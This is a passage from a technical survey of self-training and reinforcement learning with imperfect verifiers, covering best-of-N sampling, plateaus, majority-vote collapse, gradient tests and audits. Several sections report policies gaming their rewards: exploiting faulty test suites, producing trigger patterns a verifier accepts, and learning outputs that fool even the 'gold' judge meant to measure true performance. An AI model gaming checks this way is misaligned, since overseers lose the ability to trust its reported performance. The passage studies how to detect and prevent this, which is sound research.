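Extra draws probably helped with the strict filter because they produced correct programs for problems it had not covered before. The total number of training programs stayed the same, so the benefit did not come from a larger training set. With the partial filter, extra draws also added programs for new problems, but those programs were less useful.

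If the partial filter excluded fully correct programs, as in the earlier APPS comparison, its precision was zero by design, and the contrast is larger than most developers would face. The experiment supports drawing more samples when the filter is accurate, but it doesn't measure the value of extra samples at a precision of, say, 80%.

### Best-of-N sampling in iterative DPO

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue for drawing only two or three outputs per problem. They study iterative *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. For each mathematics problem, their baseline draws $N$ outputs and pairs one that matches the answer key with one that doesn't. The verifier only marks outputs right or wrong, so "best of $N$" here means choosing any accepted output. Each problem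 supplies at most one pair, so hard problems get more weight as $N$ grows.

Their analysis considers a problem that produces its first accepted output on draw $N$. They estimate its acceptance rate as $1/N$ and assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. If the false positive rate is $\epsilon$, the chance that the accepted output is wrong works out to

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(N-1)}{1-\epsilon},$$

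up to a maximum of 1. With $\epsilon = 5\%$, this is 5% at $N=2$, 37% at $N=8$ and 79% at $N=16$. An estimate from a single acceptance is crude, but Rao and colleagues also prove that the risk rises with $N$ when they allow for uncertainty about the success rate.

A human audit supports the prediction. Mathematicians checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, grouped by how many attempts it took to produce both an accepted and a rejected output. They rejected 28% of the solutions when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. They required sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, so these figures include lucky guesses that an answer key cannot detect.

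But more false positives did not consistently produce worse models. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after four iterations.

| Model | Before training | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |

Only Llama did worse with more draws. When Rao and colleagues gave every Llama run the same 5,000 training pairs, accuracy was between 21.3 and 21.4 at every $N$. These results show little benefit from the extra computation, but they do not show general harm.

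The experiment with wrong answer keys is harder to reconcile with their argument. They replaced 20% of the keys with "0", which a model can easily match by mistake. The loop found an output matching the false key on 28.1% of the corrupted problems with 16 draws and 4.3% with two. Yet Llama finished at 19.1% with 16 draws and only 12.7% with two. Rao and colleagues attribute the poor result with two draws to a shortage of useful training pairs. The additional correct data seem to have outweighed the additional errors here.

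PACE, the paper's preferred method, draws two outputs. If both fail, it shows the model one failed attempt and the correct answer, asks for a corrected solution, and checks whether the new reasoning leads to that answer. PACE scored 22.2 with Llama, 57.5 with Qwen3-4B and 57.6 with Qwen3-8B, in about a fifth of the time that 16 draws took. It also scored highest when the answer keys were corrupted, at 20.4%. This is good evidence that correcting failures can be faster than searching for rare successes, but PACE differs from the baseline in more than the number of draws.

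Rao and colleagues give a second argument, which applies even to a perfect verifier. To raise the success rate on a problem from $1/N$ to $\eta$, the policy must move a KL divergence of at least about $\eta\log N$ minus a constant from its starting point. Going from one success in 16 to one in two requires a divergence of at least 0.73. But any method that reaches the same success rate must move the policy at least that far, however it finds the training example. Larger changes may make training less stable, but they are part of learning harder problems.

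The case against drawing many samples per round therefore depends mainly on the verifier's false positive rate. By the formula above, newly added examples become more likely wrong than right at about 11 draws if that rate is 5%, but only at about 500 draws if it is 0.1%. With no false positives, the added examples are always correct, and the remaining question is whether finding them is worth the computation.

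## Why do real self-training runs level off after a few rounds?

Even with a correct answer key and plenty of samples, self-training rarely improves a model for long, although in theory it could. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified version of STaR converges to a perfect reasoner if the starting model does better than random guessing at every reasoning step. For example, a problem might have two steps and two possible results per step, with two mistakes cancelling out to give the right answer. If each round refits the model exactly to the outputs with right answers, it squares the odds of a correct step. A model that starts out getting each step right 60% of the time then reaches 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds, even though some of the accepted reasoning is wrong.

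Real runs usually stop improving after three to five rounds, as Zeng and colleagues note. The proof by Chang and colleagues assumes unlimited samples, a correct answer key, some chance of producing every correct step, and the same problems in training and testing. Each of these assumptions can fail, which suggests four explanations for a plateau:

| Explanation | Verifier's score on training prompts | True success on training prompts | True success on new prompts |
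|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | fluctuates around a level | fluctuates around a level | fluctuates around a level |
| Wrong target | rises, or stays high | stalls or falls | stalls or falls |
| Exhausted coverage | levels off | levels off | levels off |
| Overfitting to reused prompts | rises | rises | stalls or falls |

Coverage runs out when the policy has nothing left to gain on the problems it solves and never produces a correct output on the rest. The usual measure of coverage is *pass@K*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $K$ attempts, for a large $K$. Noise and exhausted coverage look alike in the table, but more samples per round should raise a plateau caused by noise.

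### ReST and ReST-EM

The first ReST experiments were too short to show much of a plateau. On a German-to-English translation task, Gulcehre and colleagues report an average reward-model score of 70.9 out of 100 after supervised training, 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps, a further gain of 5.3 points. On another translation data set, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

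These scores come from the reward model that filtered the training data, so they can't be used to detect that model's errors. Exploiting such errors was a real risk, because an online reinforcement learning algorithm quickly learned to exploit two other automatic measures of translation quality. However, human raters judged ReST's translations better than the supervised model's, so at least some of the improvement was real.

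ReST fine-tunes each new policy from the previous one. ReST-EM, the simplified version in *Beyond Human Data*, fine-tunes the base model afresh in every round to limit the policy's drift from it. With training problems from APPS, the two starting points gave similar results on new APPS problems, but restarting from the base model gave much better results on HumanEval.

ReST-EM levelled off quickly. On MATH, Google's PaLM 2-L model reached 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems. On APPS, which had only 2,342 training problems, most of the improvement came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy.

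Overfitting explains the APPS result best. Accuracy on the training problems rose with every round while test accuracy fell, and the effect was worse for the smaller data set. Noise is a less likely explanation for the small later gains on MATH. A single round with as many solutions as three ordinary rounds reached only 40.3%, so new samples from an improved policy seem to have helped more than extra samples from the original one. But these differences are small compared with the standard error, which is 0.7 points for a score of about 41% even on a test of 5,000 problems.

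### A plateau with an exact verifier

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports an experiment whose design rules out two of the four explanations. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model sees two examples of what a short program does to text, such as names or dates, and tries to write that program. An interpreter then runs the model's program on further examples that the model has not seen. Only programs that also pass those examples enter the training data, so the verifier is almost never wrong. Each round uses new tasks, so the model cannot overfit to old ones.

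Strozzi tested the model on two banks of 200 tasks. Tasks in the easier bank need programs with up to three parts, and those in the harder bank need up to four, more than the starting model had seen in training. The table shows the average change in pass@8 over four independent training runs.

| Round | Easier bank | Harder bank |
|---|---|---|
| First | +7.2 points | +5.1 points |
| Second | +1.9 points | +2.8 points |

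Gains can therefore shrink without any verifier error. But two rounds are too few to establish a plateau, and all four runs were still improving on the harder bank in the second round. One run got worse on the easier bank.

Improvement did not accelerate in any of the four runs when they were compared on the same split. The first run alone could have suggested otherwise, because its gain on the harder bank appeared to grow from 3.2 to 3.9 points when Strozzi averaged over six ways of splitting the examples.

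### Amplifying ability or extending it

Strozzi distinguishes two things that self-training might do. *Amplification* makes solutions that the starting model can already find more common. *Compounding* means that gains accelerate from round to round, or that the trained model solves tasks beyond the starting model's reach. Comparing pass@8 with pass@64 points to amplification:

| Model | Easier bank, 8 attempts | Easier bank, 64 attempts | Harder bank, 8 attempts | Harder bank, 64 attempts |
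|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the starting model with eight attempts, but its pass@64 was lower in all four runs, on both banks.

This can happen if training makes some correct solutions more common and others rarer. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 5% of the time. Its pass@8 is 34% and its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises the success rate to 30% on half the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the other half, pass@8 rises to 48% but pass@64 falls to 53%. Average accuracy triples from 5% to 15%, but the model now rarely solves problems in the second half, even with 64 attempts at each.

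Coverage in Strozzi's experiment was therefore shrinking while there was still something to learn, since the starting model could find correct programs for many tasks that the trained model failed in eight attempts. On another 11% of tasks in each bank, 64 attempts produced programs that fitted the two visible examples, but none worked on the remaining examples, so tasks like these would supply no training data.

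Zeng and colleagues found a similar narrowing in mathematics. They trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds, with 32 solutions per problem and an answer key as the verifier. Its final accuracy on MATH was higher than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (23.0% compared with 17.0%), but its pass@32 was lower (57.2% compared with 60.8%). The variety of equations in its correct solutions also dropped sharply during training. With a different model on APPS, however, both accuracy and pass@32 were higher than after supervised fine-tuning.

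Their method, B-STaR, tries to keep the policy exploring. Before each round, it tests several sampling temperatures, which control how random the outputs are, and several reward thresholds. It uses a small set of training problems and picks the settings with the highest average *balance score*:

$$\min\Big(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\Big)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs selected for a problem, $n'$ is the number of different correct ones among them, and $n^*$ is the number the engineer wants. The first factor is higher when there are enough correct solutions, and the second is higher when few outputs are wrong or duplicates.

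B-STaR raised the temperature from 0.5 at first to mostly 1.1 later, which made the outputs more random. It reached 27.8% accuracy on MATH and a pass@32 of 67.2%, compared with 23.2% and 62.6% for the same kind of loop with fixed settings and the same type of reward. This is good evidence that lost exploration caused part of the earlier plateau. But the balance score hardly changed over the last three rounds, from 0.673 to 0.679, so B-STaR may have delayed the plateau without removing it.

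Self-training doesn't always narrow a model's abilities. *Beyond Human Data* reports that ReST-EM improved pass@K at every $K$ tested. Zhou and colleagues' game-writing loop was still improving in its third round. Strozzi also cites ProRL, which used much longer reinforcement learning, raised pass@K at every $K$, and solved problems the base model never solved. ProRL used varied tasks, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. The crossover is therefore better evidence of what a few rounds of filtered fine-tuning do than of a general limit on self-training.

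### How accepted data sustain improvement and then stop helping

Sampling error can also cause a plateau, even with a perfect verifier. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which the model answers $n$ questions once each and then trains on the correct answers. If its accuracy is $x$, it trains on about $nx$ answers. The next model's error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{nx}$, so a better model generates more training data and can improve further.

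Without a small correction term, their guarantee for the next round's accuracy is

$$F(x) = 1-\gamma-\frac{k}{\sqrt{x}},$$

where $k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and $\gamma$ limits the share of questions on which the model may do much worse than its average.

Suppose $\gamma = 0$ and $k = 0.2$. The table shows the guarantee for a model that starts at 10% accuracy.

| Round | Guaranteed accuracy |
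|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 77% |

The guarantee then stays at about 77%. The early gains come from accepting more answers each round, but at most $n$ can be accepted, so the error cannot keep shrinking. Asking four times as many questions per round halves $k$ and raises the plateau to 89%. If the model starts below about 4%, it produces too few correct answers and the guarantee gets worse with each round.

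$F$ rises and then levels off, as accuracy does in a typical self-training run, but $F$ is only a lower bound on accuracy, so a real model could keep improving after the bound has levelled off. The constant $k$ depends on how many different models the training procedure could produce, which nobody can count for a language model. In the ReST-EM comparison, extra rounds helped more than extra samples in one round, which is some evidence that sampling error is not the main cause of the levelling off.

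Coverage also limits the theory's guarantee, which can never exceed $1-\gamma$. Questions the model almost never answers correctly raise $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues show that moving from easy to hard questions between rounds can improve the guarantee, provided that the levels differ moderately in difficulty and the model gets enough questions. Training on each level then prepares the model to answer correctly at the next.

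### When the model judges its own answers

The verifiers so far relied on a correct answer or an exact test. Without one, a developer can ask the model to judge its own outputs, assuming that checking an answer is easier than finding it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this can help by the *generation-verification gap*, which is the accuracy of the outputs after filtering minus their accuracy before. If fine-tuning reproduces the filtered outputs accurately, a round improves the model by about this much.

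For a single prompt, the gap follows from the formula for a filter's precision. With a success rate $s$, an acceptance rate $a$ and Youden's J for the verifier's current judgements,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J\,s(1-s)}{a}.$$

The gap is zero if the verifier can't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones ($J=0$) or if every output is already correct ($s=1$). If the verifier ever accepts incorrect outputs, the gap also approaches zero as correct outputs become rare. A model can therefore stop improving in any of these three cases.

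Song and colleagues ran several rounds on grade-school mathematics problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. When the model scored answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap nearly vanished after one round. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@K rose for small $K$ and fell for large $K$, as in Strozzi's experiment. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

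The first round can also look unusually good because the model learns the test's answer format. Fine-tuning taught the two smaller models this format, which is why they improved by more than their initial gap. That improvement happens only once, so some of the slowdown in later rounds is due to its absence.

Checking is not always easier for a model than answering. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models with up to 72 billion parameters had gaps below one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points, while smaller models had gaps of about zero. The smaller models apparently lacked the reasoning needed to check a Sudoku grid, even though checking one is simple in principle.

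In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by replacing the model's judgements with correct ones. They used "Knights and Knaves" puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In an ordinary round, the model voted several times on its own solutions, and preference training favored the ones it judged correct. An *oracle* round judged them against the true solutions instead.

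| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% |
| One oracle round | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one oracle round | 53.2% |

The small gain in the third round may not be real. Qi and colleagues tried several voting thresholds in each later round, and the table gives the best result. Picking the best result inflates the score, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Another threshold in the third round gave only 40.4%.

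The model's own judgements were the main limit here. After one self-judged round, a model gained another 12.5 points from training on the same kind of prompts with correct verdicts from an oracle, so it had not run out of useful outputs or prompts. Better judgements can nearly close the gap with oracle training. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it revised its answers over several turns of its own feedback, compared with 53.6% with an oracle. A 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% after one self-judged round.

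### Majority votes and confidence scores

An even simpler method treats the policy's most common answer as correct. At first, it works better than the accuracy of those answers would suggest. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If eight outputs are all wrong and only two agree, the majority vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly rejects the other six.

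This advantage disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. If all eight outputs give the same wrong answer, they all match the majority vote, so every output is wrongly rewarded, the training reward is perfect and the updates stop.

Short runs on small problem sets can help considerably. Gupta and Joshi report that majority-vote training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, though that model may have seen the problems before. Longer runs on large training sets collapsed by about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings. In a separate run, the accuracy of the policy's outputs fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

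He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both outcomes as *sharpening*. Majority votes reward the answer the model already gives most often. Other methods reward its confidence directly. For example, *self-certainty* measures how far the model's predictions for the next token are from a uniform distribution over all tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

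Here $U$ is the uniform distribution and $|y|$ is the length of the output. The reward is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, whether or not they lead to a correct answer. All these methods strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps if confidence is correlated with correctness and hurts otherwise.

In their experiments, performance first rose and then fell with every such reward. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict quickly how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers.

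Small data sets prevented collapse, even when the initial majority answers were all wrong. One likely reason is that a policy's answers to a few problems quickly become unanimous, so the updates stop before they do much damage elsewhere. In ReST-EM, by contrast, the smaller problem set led to more overfitting.

Confidence rewards can also seem stable in a short experiment. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted through all 150 steps. Longer runs in other studies collapsed even with a changing scorer.

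Average accuracy may hide the damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems after majority-vote training and learned to solve only 0.7% as new ones. Their average accuracy on a single attempt still stayed level or rose, because they became more reliable on other problems they could already solve.

A wrong target best explains these collapses, because external checks can prevent them. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean can verify it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a model trained on correct answers. He et al. also found that a model kept improving without the same collapse when it checked its own solutions on tasks where checking is much easier than solving.

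## How can one tell noise from a wrong target, and what fixes each?

A reward curve usually doesn't show why a run has levelled off. An engineer can learn more by saving the stalled policy and continuing to train it in separate branches. One branch might draw four times as many fresh outputs per step, another might use a quarter of the step size, and a third would keep the original settings for comparison. The engineer then scores each branch on new prompts, once with the verifier and once with the overseer's judgement or the closest practical substitute.

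| Verifier reward, compared with the unchanged branch | Oracle reward | Likely reason for the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Sampling noise |
| Higher | Level or lower | Wrong target |
| Level | Level | Something other than noise |

The test works because larger samples and smaller steps lower the noise floor but leave the bias floor unchanged. In the last case, the run may have reached the verifier's optimum, or it may have no correct outputs left to learn from. One round of training on correct verdicts can show which happened. If the oracle reward then rises, as it did by 12.5 points in Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the verifier was what limited the run.

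Small mistakes can spoil the comparison. Many engineers habitually raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which cancels much of the noise reduction. A branch with a quarter of the step size needs about four times as many steps to get as far. The evaluation also needs enough outputs. At a success rate near 50%, scoring each branch on 1,000 independent outputs gives the difference between them a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

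### Verifier reward against oracle reward

A widening gap between the two rewards is more worrying than a constant one, which means that the verifier makes errors but not that the policy is learning them. In Zhang's experiment with weak test suites, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend.

A second run with correct rewards helps show what causes the trend. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same prompts, using correct answers as the answer key in one run and the policy's majority answers in the other. The gap between majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the correct-answer run, so the growth came from training on the votes.

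The oracle itself must be hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that trained against reasoning judges and learned to write outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge meant to measure their true performance. Both rewards rise in such a run, so an engineer using the table above would wrongly conclude that the run was fine.

### When seeds disagree

Repeating a run with different random seeds can show whether it has more than one possible end point. Runs limited by ordinary noise fluctuate around the same level. If some runs keep improving while others collapse, chance determines which end point each run reaches.

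A few successful seeds are weak evidence that training is reliable. If one run in five collapses, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. Larger batches may make the runs agree, but they may all collapse. With ten times as many outputs per step, the chance that the one-in-100,000 exploit described earlier appears within 170 steps rises from 58% to above 99.9%, although each appearance then has less weight in the update.

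### Testing the gradient directly

Wilson and colleagues also developed a test that needs correct answers for a few hundred prompts but no additional training. They split the prompts into halves $A$ and $B$ and compute gradients on each half, using the verifier's rewards for $G_v$ and the correct rewards for $G_*$. They then compare directions across the halves:

$$X = \cos(G_v^A, G_*^B), \qquad Y = \cos(G_*^A, G_*^B), \qquad Z = \cos(G_v^A, G_v^B), \qquad c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}.$$

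Noise makes even two correct gradients disagree, so $X$ alone is misleading. Dividing by $\sqrt{YZ}$ removes this effect and estimates the cosine that an unlimited batch would give. A value near 1 means the verifier's average gradient points in the right direction, while a value clearly below 1 means its direction has an error that larger batches won't remove.

The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before training. The length rule rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest wrong ones.

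| Reward | Wrong verdicts | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct verdicts, flipped by the length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct verdicts, flipped by the length rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

The same error rate can therefore be almost harmless or ruinous, depending on whether errors on different prompts push the parameters in the same direction. Estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error.

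A good result applies only to the current policy, so the reward model's 0.98 does not show how it would score outputs the policy has not yet found. Majority voting also passed the test at step 20, but by then the majority answer in the run it trained was correct on only 77.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 84.5% for the run with correct rewards. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors at successive steps shared a slight common direction, so they accumulated a little faster than independent noise would. In a ten-step comparison, doubling the batch did not close the gap on the hardest problems, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no gap.

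### Estimating the remaining gap from replications

Sample average approximation has its own test of whether a solution is good enough. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan describe the *multiple replications procedure*, which Mak, Morton and Wood developed. It takes a candidate solution $\hat x$, draws $N$ fresh samples, and minimizes the average cost over them. The estimated gap is how much better the sampled minimum looks than the candidate on those same samples:

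$$\hat G = \hat g_N(\hat x) - \min_x \hat g_N(x).$$

The procedure repeats this with $R$ independent batches, usually 20 to 30. If the estimates have average $\bar G$ and standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95% upper bound on the true gap is

$$\bar G + 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R}.$$

Using the same samples for both terms cancels much of the noise. The optimizer's curse still makes the estimate too high on average, so the bound is conservative.

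In the running example, with curvature 0.1 and a variance of 1 per sample, even a perfect candidate has an estimated gap of $5/N$ on average, where $N$ is the number of samples per batch. With 500 samples per batch and 25 batches, the average is 0.01 and the upper bound is typically about 0.015. With 5,000 samples per batch, the bound falls to about 0.0015. A large estimate can therefore mean either that the candidate is poor or that the batches are too small.

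Now suppose a faulty verifier supplies the costs and adds a constant error of 0.1 to the gradient. A candidate at the verifier's optimum has a true gap of 0.05 from the overseer's optimum. All 25 batches use the same verifier, so the bound is still about 0.015, and it approaches zero as the batches get larger. Independent replications measure how much the answer varies from sample to sample, so they cannot detect a fault common to every sample. Measuring the distance from the overseer's optimum would require the overseer's verdicts in every batch.

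The full procedure is also impractical for a language model. A model that could memorize each batch would score perfectly on it, so the estimated gap would be the candidate's failure rate. Ordinary training may not find the best policy for a batch, which could make the estimate too small. The procedure is more useful for a short list of options, such as ten saved checkpoints, because an engineer can score every option on every batch.

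### How many outputs should an auditor check?

The overseer can test the target most directly by checking a random sample of the outputs the verifier accepted. If a share $q$ of accepted outputs are wrong, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ of them is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this chance is 4.9%, so an overseer who finds no errors in 300 outputs can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

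| Errors found in 300 outputs | 95% upper bound on the share that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

For audits that find nothing, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs.

This bounds wrong outputs as a share of accepted outputs, not as a share of all wrong outputs. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of outputs and everything it rejects is wrong. Accepted errors then make up at most 0.9% of all outputs and rejected errors 10%, so the verifier could still be accepting 8% of wrong outputs. That rate would matter a lot on problems the policy rarely solves, so auditors should sample those problems separately.

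An audit also provides little evidence about outputs from later policies. Suppose one accepted output in 10,000 uses an exploit. An audit of 300 accepted outputs has a 97% chance of missing it. If the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of 3.3 per round, as they did for made-up code results in the earlier two-style example, it will account for more than half of accepted outputs after eight rounds. But if the auditor checks a new sample of 300 each round, the fourth-round sample has about a 97% chance of containing the exploit, when it makes up only about 1.2% of accepted outputs. Several audits during a run are therefore much more useful than one large audit at the start.

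Test suites need their own audits because their errors differ from task to task. Zhang notes that if only four programs have passed a task's tests and all four are correct, up to 60% of the programs that could pass might still be wrong. Auditors also make mistakes. In Zhang's review of rewarded false positives, the share classed as definitely wrong programs fell from 69% to 60% to 48% as reviewers corrected their rules for recognizing faulty tests.

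### Averaging away noise

If the tests indicate noise, the remedies are larger batches, smaller steps, fresh samples instead of reused ones, and averaging the parameters from the end of the run. Repeated verdicts on the same output can also help if their errors are independent.

Different judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $r$ between their errors, $n$ judges are worth $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $r$ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no number of judges is worth more than about 2.3 independent ones.

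Majority voting over the policy's own answers has the same limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide its errors into two parts. The sampled majority may differ from the policy's most common answer, and that most common answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of the first error falls exponentially with the number of votes. More votes only make the second error more certain:

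| Policy's chance of a correct answer | Majority wrong with 15 votes | Majority wrong with 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | 2% |
| 40% | 79% | 98% |

In general, nobody can tell the two rows apart using only the votes, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as a large majority for a right one.

### Mixing in correct verdicts

Correcting a wrong target requires information from outside the loop. Egashira and colleagues tested how much is enough by occasionally replacing their faulty verifier with a correct one. When they used the correct verifier on every tenth step, training was mostly delayed instead of plateauing. In a 500-step run with 256 outputs per step, 12,800 of the 128,000 verdicts would then come from the correct verifier. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed, only slightly later. Preventing collapse required using the correct verifier on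 every second step.

The two-style example suggests why the frequency of correct rounds matters so much. Each round with the faulty verifier multiplies the odds of code by 3.3. A round with a correct verifier divides them by 15, because plain reasoning is right 30% of the time and code only 2%. The odds of code shrink by about a quarter per cycle if one round in three is correct, but more than double if only one in four is. Real runs will have different thresholds, but the correct rounds still have to undo the faulty ones before the exploit takes over.

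In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the steps that used it provided almost no learning signal. The policy improved mainly on the steps with correct verdicts. Skipping the faulty steps might have worked about as well and would have required much less computation.

### Choosing which answers to pay for

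Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtained correct answers for only 20% of training problems and used majority votes for the rest. They looked for problems where replacing the majority vote with the correct answer would change the update most, measured by the distance between the advantages computed from each.

Suppose five of eight outputs agree on a wrong answer, two are correct and one is wrong in another way. Replacing the majority answer with the correct one changes the advantages by a distance of 5.3. If none of the eight is correct, the distance is 2.8, because the replacement only cancels a harmful update. If the majority is already right, the distance is zero. The most valuable problems to correct are those where the policy produces some correct answers but a wrong answer is more common.

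Calculating this distance requires the answers, so Wang, Lu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict it. Their practical method, CARE, uses one classifier to find reliable majority answers and another to choose which problems to label, and discards the remaining problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Correct answers used | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
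|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing which problems to label by the true distance largely prevented collapse, but choosing them at random did not. Choosing by distance did not improve the smallest model's accuracy, however. If 40% of majority answers are wrong, labeling a random 20% of problems still leaves 32% of all problems with wrong answers. Labeling the same number of problems, but only ones whose majority answer is wrong, would leave 20%.

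CARE did better than selecting by the true distance, which requires knowing the answers. This is probably because CARE also discarded doubtful votes. Other selection methods also improved when training dropped the majority votes and used only the purchased answers. Removing suspected errors may therefore matter as much as buying corrections.

Outside information is not always necessary. *RESTRAIN* (2025) uses no correct answers. It gives each distinct answer partial credit according to how often it occurs, instead of rewarding only the majority answer, and it penalizes unreliable answers and prompts. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for ordinary majority voting and 51.4% for training on correct answers. Using the policy's own votes better can evidently prevent a collapse that the all-or-nothing reward would cause, but it still can't identify a wrong answer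 that the policy gives consistently and confidently.

### Repairing tests and retraining judges

Repairing a verifier corrects the target directly, and the worst faults are often concentrated in a few places. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites in Zhang's experiment removed about half of the false positives. Zhang's sampling check can find these suites before training. Even replacing all the weak tests barely changed performance on new tasks, so the main benefit at that scale would be a more accurate training reward.

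Repairing a verifier can introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software-engineering tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. Engineers should run new tests against known correct solutions as well as known exploits.

Retraining a judging model helps with known faults. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for short phrases that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. False positives during reinforcement learning fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses seen with the original ones. Yet a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining had moved the judge's target closer to the overseer's, but a policy under enough optimization pressure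 might still find the remaining faults.

Reference solutions can provide more general information. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model can often find a flaw in an attempt when it also sees a correct solution. They train a verifier to reproduce the feedback that the same model gives with the reference, but from the attempt alone. When a policy repeatedly revised its answers using feedback from an untrained verifier, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stalled. At the same acceptance rate, answers accepted by the trained verifier were correct three to five times as often as those accepted by the untrained one.

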